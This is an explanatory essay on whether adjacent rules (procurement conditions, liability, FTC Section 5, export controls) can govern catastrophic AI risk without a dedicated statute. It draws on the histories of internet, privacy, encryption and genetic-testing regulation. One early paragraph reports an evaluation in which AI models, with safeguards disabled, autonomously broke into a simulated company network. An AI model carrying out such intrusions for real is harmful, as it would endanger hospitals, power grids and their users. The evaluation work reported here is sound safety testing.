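# Governing a new technology through many adjacent rules instead of one statute, and whether that can manage catastrophic AI risk

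## Two ways to govern a new technology

In the United States, nobody may run a nuclear power plant without a federal licence. Congress passed a law about atomic energy in 1946, rewrote it in 1954 to let private companies in, and put one agency in charge of the field. Congress has never passed a comparable law for the internet. It has legislated on parts of it, such as online copyright and children's privacy, but nobody needs a licence to open a website and no agency exists solely to regulate the internet. An American internet company operates mostly under contract law, fraud law, the general ban on deceiving consumers, and other rules written for other purposes.

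The atomic energy law is a dedicated statute, a law that a legislature passes to govern one particular technology. The internet company is governed by adjacent rules, which are laws and conditions written for other purposes that also apply to a new technology. Many industries are governed by both. An aircraft maker needs a federal certificate for each new design, and after a crash it can also lose an ordinary lawsuit. So the practical question about a new technology is usually how much adjacent rules can control, and whether a legislature that relies on them leaves something dangerous uncontrolled.

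Legislators now face that question over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws often identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. Computation is a rough proxy for ability, but developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas they have to test a model to learn what it can do. The concern is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or enormous economic loss. Each law that uses the concept sets its own threshold for such harm.

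The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, found that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a set-up error gave them some extra starting access, so the result shows what the models can do but is little evidence of what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168. Although a break-in at one company is far from a catastrophe, the concern is that many people could use the same skill, at that price, against hospitals and power grids.

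### Four kinds of adjacent rule

A procurement condition is a requirement a government attaches to what it buys or funds. For example, a defence ministry might refuse to buy software unless the seller submits to a security audit. The purchasing agency enforces the condition, mostly by withholding or ending the contract. In the United States, a supplier that lies about compliance also risks a fraud suit under the False Claims Act, which lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Procurement conditions apply before any harm occurs, because the seller has to accept them to get paid. They bind only those who want the government's money, though a large supplier may find it cheaper to build one product to the government's specification and sell it to all its customers.

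Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Injured people enforce it by suing, mostly under the law of individual states, and judges and juries decide. In a negligence case the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused real damage. Judge Learned Hand turned the question of reasonable care into an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. A defendant should have taken a precaution if

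B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. On that reckoning a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 billion loss justifies spending up to $1 million to remove it. Product liability shifts attention from the maker's conduct to the product. The seller pays if a defect hurt someone, whether one unit came out of the factory wrong, the design was unreasonably dangerous, or the warnings were inadequate. (Arguments about design and warnings often end up looking a lot like negligence.)

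Negligence and product liability apply after harm occurs, so they prevent harm only by making companies fear having to pay for it. That deterrent is limited by what a company can pay. A company worth $1 billion that risks causing $100 billion of damage is judgment-proof for nearly all of it, meaning it could not pay, so liability deters it less than it should.

Consumer protection law in the United States rests largely on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, but many states have similar laws that let them sue. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they buy or do. Under a test that Congress added to the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair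 if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The word "likely" in Section 5 lets the FTC act before anyone is hurt. In practice the FTC works case by case, usually on products already on the market, so Section 5 works mostly after the fact. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone. It gets an order, often lasting twenty years, and can seek a fine if the company violates it.

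Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge can be sent abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the list for items with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department runs the list for weapons. Wilful violations can lead to prison. An American engineer may need a licence to explain a listed technology to a foreign colleague, even in California. The rules do not restrict what a company sells to its own country's citizens.

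Together, the four leave a gap. Procurement conditions and export controls apply in advance, but only when a company sells to the government or exports. A company that sells to private customers at home is subject to liability and Section 5, but neither requires it to show that its product is safe before release. This may be tolerable for a product that hurts people one at a time, since the maker can learn from early lawsuits, but it is much harder to defend if the first accident could be catastrophic.

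### The law of the horse

American lawyers had a general version of this argument in the late 1990s, over the internet. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on cyberspace law at the University of Chicago that its subject barely existed. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996), the printed version of his talk, recalls a former dean of the university's law school who was proud that it offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Courts hear many cases about horses, because people sell them, race them, and sue when one kicks them. Easterbrook argued that a student who read only the kicking cases would learn the law of injuries badly, and would do better to study property, contracts and torts (civil wrongs) in general, with a few horse cases included. He thought property in cyberspace was the same sort of subject, and recommended working out a sound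 law of intellectual property and then applying it to computer networks.

Easterbrook expected what he knew about computers to be out of date in five years, if not five months, and considered his own predictions worthless, so he thought any law he tailored to the technology would fit it badly. Courts had not even settled the law on photocopying, where the Supreme Court had split 4 to 4 over copying journal articles for research and appeals courts still disagreed. He first advised doing, by and large, nothing, and letting people make their own arrangements. He did want some new law to help owners and users strike bargains: clearer copyrights, property rights in domain names, and standard copying terms that computers could read and negotiate automatically. Since legislators would often get the starting point wrong, he wanted rules that people could easily reverse.

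Lawrence Lessig, who was in the audience, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) with a theory of what constrains behaviour. He named four constraints: law, which threatens punishment; social norms; prices; and what he called architecture, the way the physical world or a piece of software is built. A shopkeeper can easily obey a law against selling pornography to children because he can see that a customer is a child, which lawmakers never had to spell out. A website in the 1990s could not tell who its visitors were, so the same law was much less effective online.

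Lessig thought governments could respond by changing the software, for example by encouraging browsers that signal that the user is a minor. He also saw a danger in this approach. People seldom notice that a limit in a program is somebody's decision, so a government could regulate through software without being held accountable. He did not trust companies to fix every problem themselves either. On privacy, the businesses collecting the data had far more money and influence than the groups trying to restrain them. In the published version of *The Law of the Horse*, he confined his claim to cyberspace and declined to argue that specialised fields of law in general would teach the same lesson.

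Easterbrook and Lessig were not writing about safety tests or mass casualties, and their arguments apply unevenly to AI. Easterbrook's doubts about forecasting apply fully, since a legislature that writes today's training methods into a statute may find in two years that it has regulated the wrong thing. His remedy of bargaining applies less well because it needs parties who can find each other, as a publisher and a library can. A hospital that loses its network to a hacker using an AI model probably never had a contract with the model's developer. Lessig's reply suggests a useful check for every adjacent rule, which is whether the fact its drafters took for granted still holds. Export law, for example, developed around things that pass through ports, but the valuable part of an AI model is its weights, a file of numbers that anyone who has a copy can run.

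Twenty years later, Solow-Niederman (2019) suggested in *Emerging Digital Technology and the "Law of the Horse"* that the old question of whether technology law is a separate subject might be a distraction, because software now touches nearly every field of law. The paper's distinction between updating a concept inside an existing rule and changing the rule wholesale is more useful. American agencies have often taken the smaller step, updating, without waiting for Congress.

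### Old statutes and a gridlocked Congress

Much of the time they have had little choice. *Old Statutes, New Problems* (Freeman and Spence, 2014) explains why by comparing two hypothetical legislatures that face the same public pressure and the same filibuster, the rule that lets a minority block a bill unless a supermajority overrides it. In one, members' views form a bell curve and the two parties overlap in the middle; in the other, each party clusters near its own pole. The polarised legislature will pass fewer laws, because a compromise lies further from what each party wants. Congress has moved a long way towards the polarised case. Moderates made up more than 30 per cent of both chambers in 1970 and less than 10 per cent when the paper was written, and by then Congress had gone nearly a quarter of a century without passing a major environmental statute.

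Agencies used the laws they already had. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied the Clean Air Act, which Congress had last overhauled in 1990, to greenhouse gases. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission managed competitive electricity markets under a 1935 mandate to keep rates "just and reasonable". Freeman and Spence found both agencies more careful than their critics feared. Officials worried about hostile hearings, budget cuts, losing in court, and the White House office that reviews the costs of new rules, which has tended to press for weaker ones. The energy commission encouraged states to join regional grid organisations but never required them to. Agencies did not pursue every option. The Fish and Wildlife Service, for example, could have tried to use the Endangered Species Act against carbon emissions, but it would have had to connect a particular oil well to the melting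 ice that threatens the polar bear.

Stretching an old statute therefore produces rules, but lawyers narrow them to fit its wording. Freeman and Spence thought judges should make this easier. They argued that with Congress not legislating, the case for deferring to agencies was stronger than ever, because agencies know their fields better than courts do and Congress had entrusted them with the statutes. They also expected adaptations that survived in court to last, since industries would adjust to them.

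The Supreme Court, however, has limited agencies' freedom to interpret statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it rejected the EPA's boldest reading of the Clean Air Act, which would have let the agency shift electricity generation away from coal, because Congress had not clearly authorised it. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) then ended the general practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Under *Chevron* (1984), when a statute was silent or ambiguous, judges had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even one they would not have chosen. *Loper Bright* arose from a rule that made fishing companies pay for government-mandated observers on their boats. Six justices held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, and that ambiguity alone is no reason to defer.

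Agencies kept some protection when the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*. Earlier rulings that upheld agency actions under *Chevron* still stand, and judges may still find an agency's expertise persuasive. Where a statute gives an agency discretion, courts only check that the agency stays within its limits. The Supreme Court had not deferred under *Chevron* since 2016, so the change mostly affects the lower courts. *Supreme Court Overturns Chevron Doctrine, Expands Power of Judiciary* (Dewey and Jenks, 2024) quotes differing views on how large the change will be. Freeman thinks agencies will now find it harder to adopt, carry out, enforce and defend their rules, while her Harvard colleague Andrew Mergen expects the government to keep winning many cases.

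*Loper Bright* weakens some adjacent rules more than others. Liability law, government purchasing and export licensing are less exposed. Judges made most liability law themselves and had no agency to defer to. A purchasing agency puts its conditions into a contract that the seller signs. Congress exempted export licensing from the court-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on which *Loper Bright* rests. Section 5 of the FTC Act is more exposed, because the FTC now has to persuade a judge that its reading of what the Act covers is the best one, not merely a reasonable one. An agency that hopes to find a power over AI models in a statute from the 1930s or the 1970s is the most exposed. If a judge reads the statute differently, the agency needs new language from Congress.

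## The internet

The internet grew out of networks that the US government paid for, so the earliest rules on its use were conditions on public money. From the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, paid for NSFNET, a long-distance backbone linking American universities' regional networks. Those networks could use the backbone for free for traffic that met an acceptable use policy. The version in NSFNET (1992) reserved the backbone for "open research and education" and added, "Use for other purposes is not acceptable." A company's research arm could use the backbone for open scholarly work, but the company could not run its business over it.

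The NSF loosened the policy in steps. According to its own history, it admitted commercial traffic in March 1991, though *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic* (Curran, 2015), a message to a mailing list on internet history, describes significant changes in both 1991 and 1992. In October 1992 Congress let the NSF support networks that also carried a good deal of other traffic. The NSF had never told the regional networks what to carry on their own lines, so firms that sold internet access to businesses avoided the policy by running their own backbones. In 1991 they set up a private exchange to pass commercial traffic to each other without using NSFNET. The policy ended when the NSF retired its backbone in April 1995.

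The government held on longer to the naming system, the directory that lets a computer find the machine behind an address such as example.org. In 1998 the Commerce Department began handing the job of coordinating it to a new non-profit in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). From 2000 ICANN managed the master directory under a contract with the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The government paid nothing for the work, but it could give the contract to someone else. In March 2012 NTIA cancelled the bidding because no bid met its requirements, among them a company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. ICANN won the contract that July.

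According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, the contract arguably gave the United States more influence over the naming system than other governments had. NTIA announced in 2014 that it would give up its role, and it let the contract expire on 1 October 2016. ICANN (2016) described the handover to the private sector as a process that began in 1998.

Neither arrangement gave anyone power over what a private website did to its visitors, and by 1997 the federal government had decided it wanted little such power. That July, the Clinton White House argued in its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* that the private sector should lead and that online business would not flourish "in an environment that operates as a regulated industry". In an accompanying directive (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997), President Clinton told agency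 heads to follow the same principles and encourage industry to regulate itself. He also told the Commerce Department to support moving the naming system into private hands, which led to ICANN. The directive could not stop injured people from suing, but Congress had limited their lawsuits the year before.

### Section 230 and the lawsuits over design

Under ordinary libel law, a newspaper is liable for a libellous letter it prints, while a bookshop is liable for a libellous book only if it knew, or should have known, what was in it. In the 1990s, American judges had to decide whether an online forum was more like a newspaper or a bookshop. In 1991 a federal judge in New York treated CompuServe, an early online service that did not review its forums, as a bookshop. In 1995 a state judge in New York treated a rival, Prodigy, as a newspaper because it screened out offensive posts. A company that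 moderated its forums therefore took on more legal risk than one that ignored them.

Two congressmen, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, drafted Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) to remove that penalty. Courts may not treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, and a service is not liable for taking material down in good faith. The protection does not extend to federal crimes or intellectual property, and in 2018 Congress also excluded some claims over sex trafficking. It also does not cover what a company writes itself, so lawyers dispute whether it covers a chatbot's answers.

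Courts soon read Section 230 broadly. Days after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted fake adverts on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the attack, and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. At the worst point he got an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL, but more posts appeared. Zeran argued that once AOL knew about the posts, it should be at least as liable as a bookshop would be for a defamatory book it knew about. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) a federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that a service facing liability after every complaint would delete whatever anybody complained about. Most other courts followed *Zeran* for two decades.

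Congress chose the opposite arrangement for copyright. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a service that hosts users' pirated copies is protected from liability only if it removes them when the copyright owner complains. Section 230 imposes no such duty. It is a dedicated rule for the internet, and its main effect was to stop an adjacent rule from applying. Someone injured by a post could sue its author, if they could find the author, but seldom the company that spread it.

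Lawyers eventually got around Section 230 by suing over the product instead of the posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed, after their sons died in a car crash at over 100 miles an hour. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead because the parents were treating Snap as the maker of a dangerous product, not as a publisher. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died attempting a choking "challenge" that TikTok automatically recommended to her. Another appeals court ruled that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech.

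A Los Angeles jury heard the design argument in March 2026. The 20-year-old plaintiff said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without waiting for the user. The jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended $3 million more as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

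Meta argues that Section 230 defeats the verdict because the woman was addicted to what other people had posted, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument has some force, since autoplay would not addict people to dull videos. But Meta and YouTube chose their own features, and a jury can judge that choice without judging any particular video.

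Six million dollars is trivial for companies of this size. The number of similar suits, about 2,400 in one federal group alone, is a greater threat. Meta asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to stop those cases before trial. On 10 August 2026 the court declined, holding that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not make a company immune from being sued. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that the judges did not decide how far Section 230 reaches.

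The ruling alarmed defenders of online speech. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to Fight…*, writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that services of all sizes will find it harder to end suits over users' speech early. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) makes the same complaint more bluntly, arguing that the whole value of Section 230 lay in getting bad cases thrown out at the start. A small forum may settle a weak claim if it cannot afford a trial. Meta, which brought the appeal, can afford trials, so the argument applies better to small services.

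Meta settled anyway. A case brought by four states went to trial on 18 August, and on 26 August the company agreed to pay $17 billion to 47 states, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). That is about a month of its 2025 revenue. Under the proposed deal, Meta will put a hard cap on children's daily use, stop push notifications during weekday school hours, check ages more robustly and limit "like" counts. A safety regulator might write similar product rules, but these bind only Meta. Child safety experts and some former Meta employees have long dismissed the company's earlier protections as superficial.

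A New Mexico jury found against Meta the day before the Los Angeles verdict, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). In August a judge in that state ordered the company to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Meta settled the next Los Angeles test case on 30 October, during jury selection. Its remaining co-defendant, Snap, settled during the trial, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). These settlements do not resolve the legal question, so the appeals from the first Los Angeles verdict matter more than the $6 million involved suggests.

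### Privacy law by settlement

In 1998 the FTC surveyed more than 1,400 websites to see how well industry was regulating itself on privacy. More than 85 per cent collected personal information, but only 14 per cent of the general commercial sites gave visitors any notice of what they did with it. No statute required a notice, but Section 5 of the FTC Act banned deceptive practices. That August the FTC announced a settlement with GeoCities, which hosted people's home pages. GeoCities had told its members that it would not share certain details from their registration forms without permission, but according to the FTC it had passed them to marketers. Breaking a promise to customers is an ordinary form of deception, so the FTC needed no new legal theory to bring the case.

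Under that approach, a company can avoid trouble by promising nothing. Over the next few years the FTC extended it. In 2002 the agency settled with the drug maker Eli Lilly, which had revealed the email addresses of 669 users of a reminder service for Prozac, an antidepressant, by putting them all in one message. Eli Lilly had promised confidentiality, and the FTC said it had not taken the care that promise implied. In 2005 the FTC brought a case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of stores from which thieves had stolen card details. This time it did not rely on a broken promise and called the weak security itself unfair.

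For years no appeals court ruled on whether Section 5 covered computer security, because almost every company settled. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the card details of more than 600,000 customers. The FTC sued in 2012, and Wyndham fought the case, arguing that Section 5's ban on unfair practices did not cover computer security and that the FTC had never told companies what security it expected. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) a federal appeals court rejected both arguments. The court held that a company could work out from the statute that it had to weigh the likely harm to customers against the cost of better security, and that Wyndham could hardly claim surprise, at least after the second break-in. Wyndham settled that December.

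LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, had more success against the FTC. An employee's computer had exposed a file with details of about 9,300 patients on a file-sharing network, and the FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a "reasonable" security programme. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the order. The court assumed that LabMD's carelessness could count as an unfair practice, but held that an order has to tell a company what to do or stop doing, and that no judge could enforce a general instruction to be reasonable. The FTC has since written more specific orders. LabMD had stopped operating in 2014, four years before it won, which helps explain why so few companies challenge the FTC in court.

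In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Solove and Hartzog argued that these settlements had come to work like common law, the law that judges build up case by case. Lawyers who advised companies on privacy studied each new complaint and settlement to learn what the FTC would tolerate, much as other lawyers study judgments. Solove and Hartzog thought the FTC had gone beyond enforcing companies' promises and developed baseline protections, some specific enough to resemble rules. They also thought the settlements had more influence on American privacy practice than nearly any statute.

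The comparison is limited because common-law rules come from judges who have heard both sides, while a settlement records what one company accepted to end a case and binds nobody else. LabMD's victory, which came after the article, shows the difference, since the FTC had been writing similar language into settlements for years before a court examined it. Solove and Hartzog's account is still a good description of how companies behaved, and it explains how the United States got a working, if thin, privacy regime without a privacy law.

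Congress added narrow statutes. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), passed in October 1998, requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, and it lets the FTC seek fines for a first violation. The 2023 lawsuit that led to Meta's $17 billion settlement relied partly on the same requirement. Separate laws cover health records and bank records. In 2000 a majority of the FTC's commissioners asked Congress for a general online privacy law, but Congress had still not passed one by December 2026. A House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but the full House never voted on it. About twenty states have passed their own general privacy laws. The European Union adopted a general data protection law in 1995, before most Europeans had used the web, and a stricter one in 2016.

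The Cambridge Analytica scandal shows how the American rules work together. A personality quiz on Facebook harvested data from about 87 million profiles, and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used the data to target adverts in the 2016 election. Facebook had been under an FTC order since 2012 for breaking earlier privacy promises, so in 2019 the FTC could demand a penalty for violating the order, and Facebook paid $5 billion.

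New Mexico sued Meta separately under its own consumer protection law. In September 2026 a jury counted 43,899,720 violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. The judge reduced the $219 billion maximum to $25 billion, or about $570 a violation (Hendricks, *'No corporation is too powerful'*, 2026). Meta says it will appeal, and its chief legal officer called the case an attempt to tax speech (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026). Legal experts interviewed for *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) think it has a good chance of paying less. A penalty that multiplies a small fine by the number of users can reach almost any size, and companies cannot predict it.

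### Weakened encryption

Until late 1996 the US government classed strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it, as a weapon under its export rules. Anyone could use it inside the country, but sending it abroad required a licence, and the government readily licensed only versions weak enough for its intelligence agencies to break. Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web, therefore made a version with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everybody else. In August 1995, when shoppers were starting to send card numbers through Netscape's software, the French researcher Damien Doligez spent eight days using idle computers at his laboratory to break a message protected by the weak version.

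The export rules covered publishing ideas as well as selling products. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge held that the program's source code, the text programmers write and read, was speech under the First Amendment, and that requiring him to get permission to publish it was unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in 1999. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Companies could now export most retail encryption of any strength after a single review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. The litigation never produced a final ruling on whether export controls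 can cover published code. Bernstein probably deserves only part of the credit for the change, since software companies had also lobbied hard for it because they said foreign rivals were selling strong encryption freely.

The weak versions outlived the rule. Programmers had built them into browsers and websites so that foreign customers could connect, and often nobody removed them. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw they named FREAK, which let an attacker trick modern browsers and websites into using the old weak encryption, then read or alter the data they exchanged. In May, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described a similar flaw, Logjam, and reported that 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites were open to it. American users were exposed too. The drafters of the export rule had assumed that goods made for foreigners stay with foreigners,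 which was reasonable for missiles but not for software that runs everywhere.

### How long the rules took

Deciding when a harm became known takes some judgement. The table uses the date of the first prominent public warning, or for Wyndham the first break-in, and compares it with the date of the first rule or ruling that had a real effect.

| Harm | Became known | Rule that reached it | Years |
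|---|---|---|---|
| Websites passing on visitors' details | 1995, first FTC workshop on online privacy | GeoCities settlement, 1998 | 3 |
| Collecting data from children | 1996, report by a campaign group | COPPA, in force 2000 | 4 |
| Weak security at Wyndham | 2008, first break-in | Appeals ruling and settlement, 2015 | 7 |
| Facebook data used by Cambridge Analytica | 2018, press reports | FTC penalty, 2019; New Mexico judgment, 2026 | 1; 8 |
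| Instagram's effects on teenagers | 2021, press reports | Verdicts and settlements, 2026 | 5 |
| Encryption weakened for export | 1995, Doligez's break | Relaxed export rules, 2000 | 5 |

The one quick response came from the FTC in 2019, when it already had an order against Facebook and needed to show only that the company had broken it. In the slower privacy and security cases, lawyers first had to persuade a court that an old rule applied, or Congress had to write a new one, and the practices mostly continued in the meantime. When the states caught up with Meta, five years after the first reports about Instagram, the company was still in business and could pay $17 billion.

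## Genetic testing

When companies started selling DNA analysis to the public, two federal agencies already had powers over medical tests. One oversees laboratories and the other oversees medical devices, including test kits. For decades, though, neither checked whether the results of most genetic tests meant anything for a person's health.

Congress passed the laboratory law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), in 1988, after newspapers reported that laboratories were misreading Pap smears and missing cancers. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, enforces it. A laboratory that tests human samples for medical purposes needs a certificate and has to admit inspectors. If it runs complex tests, its director must be a physician or hold a doctorate in a relevant science. It also has to analyse samples whose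 contents the examiners know several times a year.

These checks catch inaccurate measurements but not unfounded conclusions drawn from accurate ones. Suppose a company tells a customer that she carries a DNA variant that raises her risk of a heart attack. Whether she carries the variant is a question of analytical validity, and whether people who carry it have more heart attacks is a question of clinical validity. CLIA covers only analytical validity, so a laboratory can pass every check and still sell worthless predictions.

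The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the expertise to judge clinical validity. Congress gave it broad power over medical devices in 1976, and it used that power on the test kits that manufacturers sold to laboratories. It mostly left alone laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself. *FDA and CMS Statement* (Shuren and Hughes, 2024) explains that when the FDA adopted this policy, such tests were generally simple and made in small numbers for local patients. Most genetic tests began as laboratory-developed tests, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014), so most reached patients without FDA review. The policy stayed in place after large laboratories began selling complex tests nationwide.

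### One man, three answers

In 2009 and 2010, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, posed as customers of four companies that sold genetic tests online. They bought ten tests from each company, at $299 to $999 a test, and sent each one two DNA samples from each of five volunteers. One sample carried the volunteer's real details, and the other an invented age, ethnicity and medical history. They then compared the companies' predictions for 15 common diseases.

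Gregory Kutz, who ran the investigation, presented the results to a House subcommittee in *Direct-To-Consumer Genetic Tests* (Kutz, 2010). For a 48-year-old man, one company predicted a below-average risk of prostate cancer, two an average risk and one an above-average risk. The three companies that tested him for high blood pressure gave three different answers. Across the five volunteers' real profiles, the companies contradicted one another in 51 of 75 comparisons. Two companies told a man who had worn a pacemaker for 13 years that he had a below-average risk of the heart condition it treated. When investigators resubmitted the 48-year-old's DNA as that of a black man, one company returned results for only 3 of the 15 diseases, because researchers had mostly studied people of European descent. The company had asked for his ethnicity before he paid but had not mentioned this limitation.

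These contradictions could arise even if every company read the DNA correctly. One company based its prostate cancer prediction on 5 genetic markers and another on 18, and the geneticists the GAO consulted thought the science was too immature to predict an individual's risk from either set. A CLIA inspection would not have found the problem. Kutz stressed that the investigation was not a rigorous scientific study, and four companies are too few to represent the dozens then in business. Even so, the results are hard to dismiss, because a man's risk cannot be below average, average and above average at once. One of the companies blamed the contradictions partly on a lack of federal guidance.

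The GAO had found similar problems in 2006, and federal agencies had responded by warning consumers. This time it referred all the companies it had investigated to the FDA and the FTC. In 2014 the FTC settled with GeneLink, which had claimed that supplements matched to a customer's DNA could treat diabetes and heart disease. Making a health claim without evidence was a familiar violation of Section 5. The FTC could demand evidence for GeneLink's claims, but it had no power to review genetic tests before companies sold them.

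### 23andMe and the FDA

The FDA had that power over tests sold directly to the public, because its leniency towards laboratories covered only tests ordered by a doctor. It used the power against 23andMe, a California company that had been analysing saliva samples sent in by post since 2007. By November 2013 the company's website advertised reports on 254 diseases and conditions.

The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013) ordered 23andMe to stop marketing the service immediately. The agency worried that errors in testing for high-risk variants in the BRCA genes, which are linked to breast and ovarian cancer, might lead some women to have unnecessary surgery and others to miss a real danger. It also feared that customers would change their doses of drugs such as the blood thinner warfarin without seeing a doctor. In 2012 the company had applied for clearance, claiming that its test was substantially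 equivalent to products already legally on sale, but it never supplied the further information the FDA requested. The agency counted more than 14 meetings and calls and hundreds of emails with the company since July 2009.

Device law required 23andMe to show that its test worked, and the company had not done so. The FDA could therefore act without finding an injured customer or proving that anyone had been misled. This is a before-the-fact rule at its strongest, and it came from a statute written long before anyone sold DNA analysis by post. Even so, the FDA sent the letter more than five years after the company started selling.

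23andMe complied, and for almost two years it sold new American customers only ancestry reports and their raw genetic data, according to its own history of the dispute. In February 2015 the FDA authorised its test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, and announced that it intended to exempt similar carrier tests from advance review, according to ESMO's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Direct to Consumer Genetic Carrier Test*. Reports on the risk of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases followed in 2017, and a report on three BRCA variants in 2018. In 2023 the FDA cleared the company to report 41 more BRCA variants.

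The FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Tests* explains that the agency now scrutinises tests according to their risk. A company needs clearance for its first test of general health risks, and can then add most others without review if it meets set conditions. Tests for inherited cancer risk always need clearance. The FDA does not review ancestry tests, and it generally ignores low-risk "wellness" tests, such as those that claim to predict athletic ability. One of the GAO's experts had called such claims "complete garbage", but a wrong prediction puts a child in little danger.

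### Ten words about laboratories

Tests ordered by doctors remained outside this system. The FDA had suggested in 1992 that it could regulate them, but backed down when laboratories objected. In 2014 it proposed to phase in regulation over nine years. A House committee told the agency in 2016 to stop and wait for legislation, but Congress passed none of the bills its members introduced.

In May 2024 the FDA, acting on its own, added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products. The rule would have phased in medical device requirements over four years, with advance review starting last. The agency estimated that it would initially affect about 79,000 tests at 1,181 laboratories, and promised to enforce it less strictly for tests already in use. The laboratories' trade association sued within the month, and on 31 March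 2025 Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck the rule down nationwide.

Jordan started from the statute's definition of a device, which includes "instrument", "apparatus", "machine" and "implant". He read these as physical objects, and held that a laboratory performing its own test provides a professional service. A radiologist uses a machine to take an X-ray, he reasoned, but does not become a device manufacturer by reading it. He added that if the FDA had held the power to regulate these tests as devices since 1976, Congress would have had little reason to pass CLIA in 1988. Device violations can also be crimes, so under the FDA's theory thousands of laboratory workers had been breaking the law for nearly fifty years, protected only by the agency's leniency.

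The FDA had argued that a test is a system of physical parts, whoever assembles them, and that the two laws serve different purposes. It had the stronger argument on CLIA, which does not cover clinical validity and so would still have had a separate role if the FDA had reviewed every test. Jordan had a stronger argument from the legislative record, since the House report on the 1988 law described how the federal government regulated laboratories at the time and did not mention device law. The FDA also weakened its case by choosing for decades to barely use its power, which made that power easier for a judge to doubt.

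Papagiannopoulos suggests in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that the FDA might have won before *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies. That is possible, but Judge Jordan thought this statute was clear, and even before *Loper Bright* courts did not defer to an agency when a statute's wording was clear.

The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA deleted the ten words. In *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), the agency estimated the lost benefits at about $3.7 billion a year and the savings at about $1.4 billion. The ranges around the two figures overlap, and neither figure includes effects on innovation. No federal agency now checks the clinical validity of most laboratory-developed tests, and the FDA would probably need a new law to do so. Shuren and Hughes had rejected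 the alternative of expanding CLIA because CMS lacks the expertise to judge whether a test works.

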